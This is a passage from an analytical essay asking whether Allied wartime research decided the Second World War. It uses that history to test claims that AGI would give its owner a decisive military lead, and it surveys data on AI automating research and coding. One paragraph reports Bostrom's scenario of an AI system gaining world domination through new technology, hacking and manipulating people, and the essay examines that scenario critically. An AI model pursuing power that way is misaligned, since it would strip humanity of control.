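The analysts who worked beside commanders have the best-documented successes, but historians have questioned those too. In *Rational Action* (2015), William Thomas disputes the story that scientists brought reason to officers who relied on habit. He argues that planners already compared, tested and revised their methods, and that the early analysts knew this. The analysts added time, data and some mathematics to that work. The sharper contrast between scientist and soldier came mostly from writers after the war.

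The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool supports Thomas's view. Gilbert Roberts, an officer the Navy had retired because of tuberculosis, set it up in early 1942 with a staff of mostly young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service. They re-enacted convoy battles on the floor of a large room and worked out where the attacking U-boats must have been. From this they devised new manoeuvres for escorts and taught them to thousands of officers. Their method was as analytical as the work of Blackett's group, but it came from the Navy itself.

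Erik Rau, who has studied how operational research spread in Britain and the United States, explains its growth partly by politics within organizations. New equipment such as radar created a need for people who understood both the device and the command that used it, and scientists, officers and agencies each wanted to control that role. Bush kept the OSRD out of operational research until 1943, partly because he feared damaging the agency's relations with the services.

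Rau's account explains why commands adopted operational research but does not assess whether its advice worked, and Thomas's criticism is mostly about who deserves the credit. Neither overturns the case for larger convoys or shallower depth-charge settings, but both weaken the broader claim that the armed forces would not have found such answers without scientists. Some officers would have, though perhaps more slowly.

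### The cost of research

Estimates usually put US spending on the war at about $300 billion. The OSRD's $536 million was about 0.18 per cent of that.

| | Cost | Share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OSRD, all research | $536 million | 0.18% |
| Manhattan Project under the Army | $2.2 billion | 0.7% |
| B-29 bomber, design and production | About $3 billion | 1% |
| Radar bought by the armed services | More than $3 billion | 1% |

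The radar figure is uncertain. *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, an article in Physics Today, gives more than $2 billion for developing and producing American radar, which would be about 0.7 per cent.

MIT spent about $100 million of OSRD money on radar. If the services bought $3 billion worth of radar and MIT's Rad Lab designed 48 per cent of it by value, they spent about $1.4 billion on sets the laboratory designed, or about $14 for every dollar it spent on research.

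These figures can support two opposite conclusions. The OSRD's defenders can say that a small sum greatly changed what billions of dollars of equipment could do. According to a wartime article in Time, the agency was spending about $135 million a year and had produced well over 200 new devices from 564 completed investigations. Defenders can argue that the money was well spent even if only a few of these devices mattered. A sceptic can reply that the OSRD's work was marginal, because more than 99 per cent of war spending went on ships, trucks, fuel, food, shells and pay, most of which owed nothing to the agency.

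The share of spending that went to research cannot settle how much science mattered, because it measures what a government gave up, not what it gained. The effects of research and production also multiply. If a radar's effect on a campaign depends on the quality of the design times the number of sets, the effect is zero without either a design or a factory. Supporters of research and supporters of production can therefore each claim the whole result, so their claims add up to more than 100 per cent.

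The research effort was also larger than its spending suggests. Gross and Sampat point out that the OSRD was shorter of skilled researchers than of funds. Its projects occupied most of the country's leading physicists, who could have done other work, such as improving production or running the services' own laboratories.

The United States spent an average of about $6.7 billion a month during the 45 months it was at war. The OSRD would therefore have repaid its cost by shortening the war by about two and a half days. It almost certainly shortened the war by at least that much, but this is far from showing that it determined the outcome.

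### America, Jump-Started

Gross and Sampat's 2023 study has the best data on what the OSRD's money produced. They transcribed the records of 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, and of the 7,910 inventions and 2,637 patents that resulted. Other records, mostly from the Manhattan Project, brought the number of patented inventions to 3,137. They then linked these to all US patents and compared places from 1930 to 1970.

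They divided the country into clusters, each of which is one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are. For each cluster they calculated an OSRD rate, the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that the OSRD had funded. In Middlesex communications it was 45.5 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent in Mercer County, New Jersey. Their main equation can be written as

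ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

with a separate β for each year. The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. What remains is whether clusters with more wartime research pulled ahead of the others after the war.

Patenting in clusters with high and low OSRD rates moved in parallel through the 1930s. In the high-rate clusters, it jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended and then rose for the next two decades. Gross and Sampat report that doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. They appear to take these percentages directly from their regression coefficients. Because both sides of the equation are in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.3 means that doubling the rate multiplies patents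 by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The exact increases would therefore be about 15 per cent by 1960 and 23 per cent by 1970. By 1970 the clusters with the heaviest wartime investment were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with none.

Most of the effect came from electronics, and nearly all of it from the 5 per cent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s. The growth did not depend on the OSRD's own contractors or on patents that cited its inventions. It was about as strong in clusters that received little government research money after the war as in those that received a lot. Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research attracted firms and inventors, who then attracted others.

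The design cannot rule out every other explanation. War production might have helped the same places and technologies, although tests found little sign of this. Some of the gap opened because clusters with little OSRD research declined, which suggests that inventors and firms moved between places. In a separate comparison, American patenting in the technologies the OSRD funded most heavily grew over 50 per cent more after the war than British and French patenting did. But Germany had bombed Britain and occupied France, so part of that difference may come from the war itself.

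Gross and Sampat's study measures invention after the war. They call the OSRD's research "crucial to the Allied victory" in their historical background, but none of their data test that claim. Patents are also a poor guide to military value. Setting depth charges to explode at shallower depths and enlarging convoys produced no patents, and a device that arrived too late for the war might lead to dozens.

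### What a counterfactual would have to show

The claim that science decided the war implies that the war would have ended differently without it. Edgerton compares any technology with the best available alternative, not with nothing. If the OSRD had not existed, the Naval Research Laboratory, the Army's laboratories, Bell Laboratories and the British would have continued their work, and many of the same physicists would have joined them. The right comparison is therefore between the devices the Allies had and those they would have had without the OSRD, perhaps a year later and in smaller numbers.

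A counterfactual would then have to include the enemy's reaction. If 10 cm radar had come later, Metox would have helped U-boats for longer, but German factories would also have spent less on countermeasures. The counterfactual would next have to estimate the effect on a campaign, as McCue's model does for the Bay of Biscay. The model estimates that without patrols there, the Allies would have lost up to 145 more merchant ships.

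Historians most often skip the last step, which is to connect the campaign to the outcome of the war. At about 5,000 tons each, those 145 ships come to 725,000 tons. Allied yards built roughly 14 million tons of merchant shipping in 1943, so they could have replaced the lost ships in less than three weeks. In the middle of 1942, when U-boats were sinking ships faster than the yards could build them, the same losses would have done far more harm. The losses would also have included cargoes and sailors that no shipyard could replace. Research therefore seems to have mattered most before the Allies had overwhelming production.

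A later German defeat in the West would not necessarily have changed who won, because the Soviet army was already advancing by the summer of 1943. It might have changed how far west that army got, how many people died and whether the first atomic bomb fell on Germany. Removing the OSRD entirely would also have delayed the bomb. Nobody has worked through this whole chain of events for any major Allied device. The nearest thing to an overall estimate is Blackett's half a year or a year, which concerns better use of aircraft the Allies already had.

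## The argument that AGI would repeat the advantage

Nobody has shown that wartime research decided the war, and in most fields the Allies led by a few years at most. Several writers on AGI expect it to give a much larger advantage of the same kind. They argue that an AGI could do the work of a scientist or engineer, and that its owner could run as many copies as the owner's computers allowed. The copies would produce military inventions of every kind far faster than human laboratories can, so a short lead in getting AGI would become a long lead in weapons.

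The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom argued that if an AI system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the project that built it would probably have no close rival, since competing projects are usually months or years apart. He thought such a system could gain power by inventing new technology, hacking and manipulating people, among other means.

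### Turning a short lead into a long one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to rivalry between states in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers taking an army from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when he says the American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be as decisive.

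The Gulf War is a less clear example than he suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that coalition technology was so deadly partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries ahead of their lines. A better-trained army with the same outdated tanks would have lost fewer of them.

A short lead in reaching AGI could become a long lead in technology. Suppose AGI multiplies the normal pace of progress by *s*, and one side gets it *T* years before the other. In that time the leader makes *sT* years' worth of normal progress and its rival makes *T*, so the gap is (*s* − 1) × *T* years.

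| Pace of progress with AGI | Rival gets AGI 3 months later | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 2 years' gap | 9 years | 18 years |
| 30 times normal | 7 years | 29 years | 58 years |
| 100 times normal | 25 years | 99 years | 198 years |

At ten times the normal pace, opening a gap of 20 to 30 years takes a lead of 2.2 to 3.3 years, which is the top of Aschenbrenner's range. He also says that a lead of only months might be decisive. That would require a speed-up closer to a hundredfold, unless the AI systems were themselves the weapon, for instance through hacking. The table measures what each side knows how to build, which will be ahead of what it has built and trained its forces to use.

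The best-known case for a factor of ten is William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the cost of running an AI model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers that could work at once grows about 25-fold a year. If human and AI research effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end.

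A thirteenfold increase in research effort would produce less than a thirteenfold increase in discoveries, because some research has to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics and computer science, and much slower progress in drug development and particle physics. They also note that training runs could grow only about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other inputs.

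They use the Manhattan Project to show that leaders would have had far less time to think, not that one side would have won. If the century after 1925 had passed ten times faster, the project would have begun in October 1926 and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months later. They add that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The median response lag in the electronic war would shrink from about four months to 12 days for both sides.

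### Thirty years ahead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could dominate the world even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many competitors. It starts from the prediction of AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

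Kokotajlo's evidence was that military technology since the Industrial Revolution had often made everything 30 years older useless. Steamships with iron hulls outclassed the best fleets of 1850 within a decade. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910, and put the difference at about 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. On that scale, the chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) for a lead of *d* points, so 400 points means odds of ten to one. The German example is doubtful, because an army that still moved largely by horse and depended on imported oil might have run out of fuel before it won. But if 30 years was enough at the old pace, Kokotajlo reasoned, then between four months and three years would be enough at 10 to 100 times that pace.

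He expected the leading project to stay ahead by keeping its inventions secret while using everything its rivals published. Spying would not speed up as much as research, because spies would still be people working inside human institutions. The Soviet Union had agents in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later concluded that he had made a big mistake. Suppose the world makes 30 important inventions a year, and a lead of 30 years, or 900 inventions, is enough to dominate it. A project that has kept 90 inventions to itself is three years ahead, which is a tenth of the lead it needs. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 300 inventions a year, a three-year lead would amount to 900 inventions and be enough. But the project's 90 inventions now give it a lead of less than four months, which is still a tenth of what it needs.

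He still thinks that a lead of that size would be decisive and that somebody might get one. The leader could get it by making a large share of the new inventions itself. If it makes 30 per cent of the world's total and its nearest rival makes 10 per cent, and both keep their inventions secret, the lead grows by 60 inventions a year and reaches 900 after thirteen and a half years. If progress is 100 times faster than normal instead of ten times, the same shares produce a lead of 900 in 16 months.

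The argument therefore depends on whether AGI speeds up everyone's research or mainly its owner's. The gaps in the table above are based on the assumption that it speeds up only the owner's until the rival gets AGI too. If the leader sells access to its system, or rivals soon build their own, the lead stays small.

A project that keeps its discoveries secret also loses the improvements that outsiders would have made, a loss that Kokotajlo's model leaves out. In 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. At the height of the war the office issued these orders for more than half of the patents in fields such as radar and cryptography, and in some fields for 90 per cent. Gross and Sampat report that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. But the orders also led firms that were not government suppliers to stop patenting in those subjects,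 and held back later inventions that would have built on the secret ones.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) lists a sudden "wonder weapon" and a "systemic shift" in power as separate problems. It is testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organization RAND, based on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. His example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. In a systemic shift, many armed forces adopt AGI, which changes the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or central and local command.

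The atomic bomb was a wonder weapon, but most of the OSRD's work looks more like a systemic shift. In the Bay of Biscay, one side used radar to find and the other used warning receivers to hide. The proximity fuze and the SCR-584 let gunners replace many shells with fewer, better-aimed ones, and the filter room at Stanmore centralized command of the fighters. Gross and Sampat similarly distinguish the bomb and the new medicines, which the armed forces could fit into what they already did, from radar, which required them to train a corps of operators and change their strategy.

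Mitre also told the senators that, historically, the ability to adopt a military technology has mattered more than inventing it first. The wartime cases mostly support this. Germany had better radar sets than Britain in 1939 but a worse air defence, and Japan had a 10 cm magnetron before Britain did. In his spoken testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let operators experiment with AI themselves. The Rad Lab owed much of its success to this kind of experimentation by operators.

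The Allies' advantage was the number of devices they could introduce and revise. Neither of Mitre's categories quite describes this, but his opening question to the senators does. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button. Such a model would suddenly increase the capacity to produce weapons, before anyone had decided which ones to make.

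Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into domination. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an AI system could give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in capability and undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI spread through economies gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could keep up. They might also use force or threats to stop the leader before it finished developing the system. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would meet both conditions, for example by finding submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

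James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He argues that a nuclear power could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering its bombs, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. Wartime experience supports his point about testing. British jammers failed at Coventry because they transmitted the wrong tone, and the first Naxos receivers detected nothing. Engineers corrected such faults in days or months, but an attacker whose first strike missed a few missiles would have no time to correct the fault.

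Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack because it believed a rival was about to get such a weapon, whether or not the weapon was possible. Two other contributors disagree about whether faster development would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, because she sees a long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and firms form a cartel to keep military AI systems visibly distinct from civilian ones.

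### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and his order compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. The mission links the Department of Energy's supercomputers and laboratories with AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the mission is meant less to advance science than to keep the United States ahead of other countries, particularly China.

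The stated goal of Genesis is to double scientific productivity within ten years, or about 7 per cent growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to run ten times faster. Although its founders invoke the Manhattan Project, Genesis looks more like the OSRD because it is meant to help many fields at once.

A project to build AGI would concentrate money and people on making one thing, as the Manhattan Project did. But if the argument from automated research is right, the AGI would then work on many problems for many users, as the OSRD did. The wartime record of the Manhattan Project is therefore evidence about how to build an AGI, but the record of the OSRD is better evidence about what the AGI's owner would gain.

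The Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent for domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and had about 50 of them in 1948, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe. It may have been more unwilling than unable to use its advantage, and Kokotajlo's definition requires only the ability. Even so, the monopoly lasted longer than most of the leads writers on AGI discuss.

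Others treat the Manhattan Project as a warning. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several of the project's scientists came to believe they had worked with too little caution because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. For instance, they accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A government that wrongly thought it was in a close race for AGI could take similar risks. The panic over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 shows how quickly such fears can spread. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would see an American AGI project coming and might sabotage it.

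These writers draw on quite different parts of history.

| Work | Main historical case | What the writers use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Postwar races for bombs, missiles and satellites | How far apart rival projects usually are |
| Kokotajlo | Warships, aircraft and colonial conquest | A lead of 30 years is decisive |
| Situational Awareness | The Gulf War | A lead of 20 to 30 years is decisive |
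| Forethought | The century from 1925, including the Manhattan Project | Leaders would have little time to decide |
| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | The Manhattan Project | Misjudging a rival leads to reckless choices |
| Gross and Sampat | The OSRD | How to organize research in a crisis |

Only Gross and Sampat build their argument on the OSRD, and they apply it to pandemics and climate change. The Gulf War and the fleets of 1850 show what a military can do with equipment a generation better than its enemy's, but not how it could get that far ahead while its enemy is also inventing. The OSRD is a better test of that. However, its lead over Germany in centimetric radar was only about three years, and Germany was ahead in rockets and nerve agents.

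### What the comparison gets right

The Allies' clearest lead was in the number of devices they introduced, which is probably what AGI would increase most. The number matters because the enemy's engineers can counter only so many devices at a time. Suppose they can work on four countermeasures at once and each takes four months, so they finish 12 a year. If the other side fields 12 devices a year, the engineers keep up, and each device works for about four months. If it fields 36, the engineers have no countermeasure for 24 of them. Germany was nearing this position by 1944, when its engineers were designing anti-jamming attachments that were obsolete before they entered service.

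*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds a reason to expect more breadth. Governments have organized research on the assumption that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem costs too much, and AI may make such searches cheap. The OSRD could afford them only occasionally, as when it supported animal tests of more than 14,000 compounds against malaria. It also paid for five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat contrast these programmes with radar, where the laboratory improved one design after another. Cheap parallel trials would help less with that kind of work, because each version depends on how the last one performed.

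The enemy can also avoid having to counter each device separately. Dönitz made most of the Allies' radars much less useful by ordering U-boats to stay submerged. Each U-boat lost about a week per patrol as a result, but the tactic worked whatever wavelength the Allies used next.

The resemblance is weaker for speed of adaptation, because in the wartime cases neither side was clearly quicker to counter the other's devices. If AGI let its owner counter a new device in days while the enemy still took months, that would be a new kind of advantage, larger than any the Allies had.

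The wartime analysts are a more direct comparison. They roughly doubled the effect of depth charges by changing a setting, and helped persuade the Admiralty to sail larger convoys. Such changes need no factory, so an AGI could suggest similar ones on its first day, and it could give every squadron the kind of adviser that only a few commands had in 1941. It would still need combat data that commands keep secret, and commanders would have to take its advice. Blackett's calculations on long-range aircraft were sound in 1942, but he did not win the argument until a year later.

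### Resources, allies and existing science

The Allies also out-produced their enemies, so their victory cannot show what faster invention does for a side with fewer factories. Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would supply the factories too. He thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work. At 30 per cent, it would double in under three years and grow almost fourteenfold in ten.

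That reply makes the advantage depend on building quickly, where he thinks the United States is weakest. He says China added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the American system has in total. The United States led in both research and production in 1943, but in a race for AGI one country could lead in research and another in production.

The Allies also shared what they knew. Britain gave the United States the magnetron without conditions, and American factories used it to make thousands of radar sets. In Kokotajlo's argument, the leader instead gains its advantage by keeping its discoveries to itself. He argued that rivals would find it hard to pool their research against the leader, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. The Tizard Mission suggests that relying on a few people meeting in person can make sharing easier. Seven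 men crossed the Atlantic, and Bell Laboratories was making magnetrons within weeks of seeing one.

Theft is another way to catch up. The Germans copied the magnetron from the crashed bomber within six weeks, but needed about 17 months to deliver 35 radars. Aschenbrenner expects stolen AI to be far more useful than a stolen radar. He thinks a one-hour call would be enough to explain the key methods for training a leading model, and a thief who copied the finished system could run it at once. The thief would still need enough computers, which are now harder to obtain than the engineers Telefunken lacked.

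Wartime research mostly applied existing science, as Conant said, with fission the main exception. A burst of invention may use up a stock of discoveries that took much longer to build, so five years of OSRD research is little evidence of whether a tenfold pace could last a decade. An AGI might do the basic research as well, and today's stock of unused knowledge is larger. But new basic science often needs the slow experiments that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up least.

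Gross and Sampat give several reasons not to copy the OSRD for every problem. Its customers were the armed forces and Allied governments, whereas research on climate change has to serve private firms and other users around the world. Many of these users already own equipment they would need to replace. Climate research also needs far more cooperation between governments than the Allies achieved. They think an agency like the OSRD could have filled gaps in research on Covid-19 testing and treatment, but that political divisions would have made its work harder.

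The limits that concern customers matter less for military AI, since the armed forces would again be the main user, but Gross and Sampat's point about where research happens matters more. The OSRD counted hundreds of capable firms and dozens of universities. The United States now has thousands of such firms and nearly 300 research universities, with many more abroad. It would be harder for one government to gather most of the relevant experts the way Bush gathered the country's leading physicists. Private companies are also developing AGI largely with their own money, so a government could not choose the problems and the people as freely as he did.

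### Electricity and the slow spread of general technologies

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2021), compare AI with electricity rather than with a weapon. They call both general-purpose technologies, which improve over a long period and find uses throughout an economy. Electricity eventually changed how armed forces communicated, found targets, built equipment and moved. But Ding and Dafoe argue that such effects arrive late, because people first have to invent complementary devices, train workers and reorganize factories. Much of the military benefit comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy, and goes mainly to countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology.

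On this view, a lead of a year or two in AGI would fade before it produced many weapons, because rivals would have time to adopt the technology while the leader was still learning to use it. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform war profoundly, but they doubt that it will do so quickly or that the inventor will necessarily gain the most.

Aschenbrenner's case suggests that the history of general-purpose technologies may overstate the delay to expect from AGI. With electricity, people had to design the motors, retrain the workers and plan the new factories at human speed. An AGI could do much of this work itself, and its owner could copy it in minutes. But an AGI could not order a general to reorganize his command or make a ministry buy something it distrusted, and wartime scientists met both kinds of resistance.

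Radar gives some support to each side. A Rad Lab set was flying four months after the laboratory opened, much faster than the pattern Ding and Dafoe describe. The laboratory could move this quickly because the United States already had Bell Laboratories, General Electric and a large radio industry, all products of decades of electrification. Japan lacked such an industry, and its radar fell years behind despite its early magnetron.

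## Which stages of the innovation cycle AI could shorten

An AI that did research ten times faster would not put weapons in the field ten times faster, because research is only one part of the innovation cycle. If research takes a fraction *f* of the total time and runs *s* times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole cycle runs this many times faster:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The SCR-584 gun-laying radar took 39 months to reach combat, 17 of them before the Army placed its order. The table uses the same calculation to show how a tenfold speed-up of different stages would have changed that total.

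| Stages that run ten times faster | Months they really took | New total | Speed of the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 7 | 32.7 months | 1.2 times |
| Research and building the experimental truck | 13 | 27.3 months | 1.4 times |
| Everything before the Army's order | 17 | 23.7 months | 1.6 times |
| Everything after the order | 22 | 19.2 months | 2.0 times |

The second row is probably the fairest guess for AI, because the service trials needed real guns firing at real targets. Even if all the work before the order had taken no time, the radar would still have needed 22 months, making the cycle 1.8 times faster.

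Even a small ratio can matter a lot in a war. The scenario in the second row saves nearly a year, about three times the median response lag in the electronic war. But the Army would also have had to order the radar in the spring of 1941, before the United States entered the war.

The formula gives the time one device takes, not the number of devices a side can develop at once. A team that needs 17 months for a design finishes about 0.7 designs a year, and a team ten times faster finishes seven. If the factories could produce them all, ten times as many devices would reach the front each year, although each would still arrive nearly two years after its start. If the factories could tool up for only two, the team could pick the best two of the seven.

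The formula also assumes that the later stages take as long as before, but designers with time to spare can make a device easier to build. Suppose a fast team did the SCR-584's pre-order work in 1.7 months, then spent two more months simplifying the design, which halved the 13 months of redesign and tooling. The total would be 19.2 months, compared with 23.7 without the simplification.

A software update needs no factory, because copying it costs almost nothing. Under the formula, faster research should therefore bring the largest gain in software, which is also the source of most of the evidence about AI.

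### What AI systems now do in research

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for every day of human work.

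That ratio is based on running time, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects progress to be slower than its measurements suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It also names computing power as a limit. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the researchers also had far more computers than a year earlier.

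Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to measure directly how much of the work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work entirely on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI had some part in more than 90 per cent of the work, on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI.

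If the share of work is also the share of time, the formula turns these figures into limits on the speedup. If the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, the research would run 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times faster. If the whole 90 per cent took a tenth of its old time, the research would run about 5.3 times faster. The staff's own estimate falls between the two. In a March 2026 poll answered by 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains.

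The same essay describes several tests, and Claude did best when people had set the goal and the scoring rules in advance. In one test, the model rewrites a program that trains a small AI system so that the program runs as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another, a group of agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and the ideal result in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

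Choosing what to do next was harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both sets.

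An independent test found a similar division. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The test covered only two papers, and better models may do better. But the questions were open, as they usually are in research, and the graders knew the subject and had no stake in the agents' success.

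Making a radar lock onto an aircraft was a wartime problem with a clear test, since engineers could try the radar on Griggs's light plane over Cambridge, and current AI systems might speed up much of the calculation and circuit design. Deciding whether centimetric radar deserved the effort was a matter of judgement, and Germany lost far more time by getting that decision wrong than through slow engineering.

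AI research is also unusual because its experiments run on computers, whereas weapons such as the proximity fuze need physical trials. Forethought estimates that a 1,000-fold rise in research effort would be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, but it raises the target to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments and scarce equipment. Its cautious projection is a ten-million-fold rise, which far exceeds that target.

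That allowance works only if more thinking can replace experiments. If some experiments have to happen, and in order, they belong to the part of the formula that does not speed up. Forethought answers that AI researchers could replace many experiments with simulations and design the rest far better. It also points out that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. The point about averages is a good reply for science as a whole but a weaker one for weapons, because a fuze needs both its battery and its circuit, and a breakthrough in one does not make up for a delay in the other.

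### From code to finished software

Software shows what happens after research gets faster, because programmers leave a record of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared people who had adopted AI tools with similarly active people from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: tools that complete lines as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

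| What the programmers produced | Output compared with similar programmers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrank at each stage of software development. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the later stages' dependence on people, who still have to review changes, fit them together and decide when a program is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another, of 0.25. That is close to zero, the value at which extra code is useless without extra reviewing.

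A simple case shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose the AI's code and the human effort after it count equally. The standard equation for such a case is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1. If the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. If it grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. Amdahl's law is the same equation with an elasticity of 0.5, and there unlimited code would double the output. The programmers' results therefore fell off more steeply than the formula at the start of this section would predict.

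Many more new applications have appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and in Google's store for browser add-ons since the middle of 2025. But their total use in their first three months was no higher than that of earlier new applications, and a larger share of them had almost no users. Either many were poor or people need time to find the good ones, and the data are not enough to determine which.

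The study leaves out most software that firms write for their own use. This is the closer parallel to military software, which a commander can order installed without an app store. People also chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways other than their previous activity, which the comparison takes into account. An earlier randomized trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, so even the first stage did not always speed up.

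Anthropic has met the same obstacle. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Checking the code became a new bottleneck, so a version of Claude now reads every change first. Anthropic found in retrospect that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Because AI can also review code, the attenuation that Demirer and colleagues measured may shrink. But someone is still responsible for the two-thirds of bugs that the automatic reviewer would have missed, and in a weapon such faults can kill the crew.

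### Fielding and feedback

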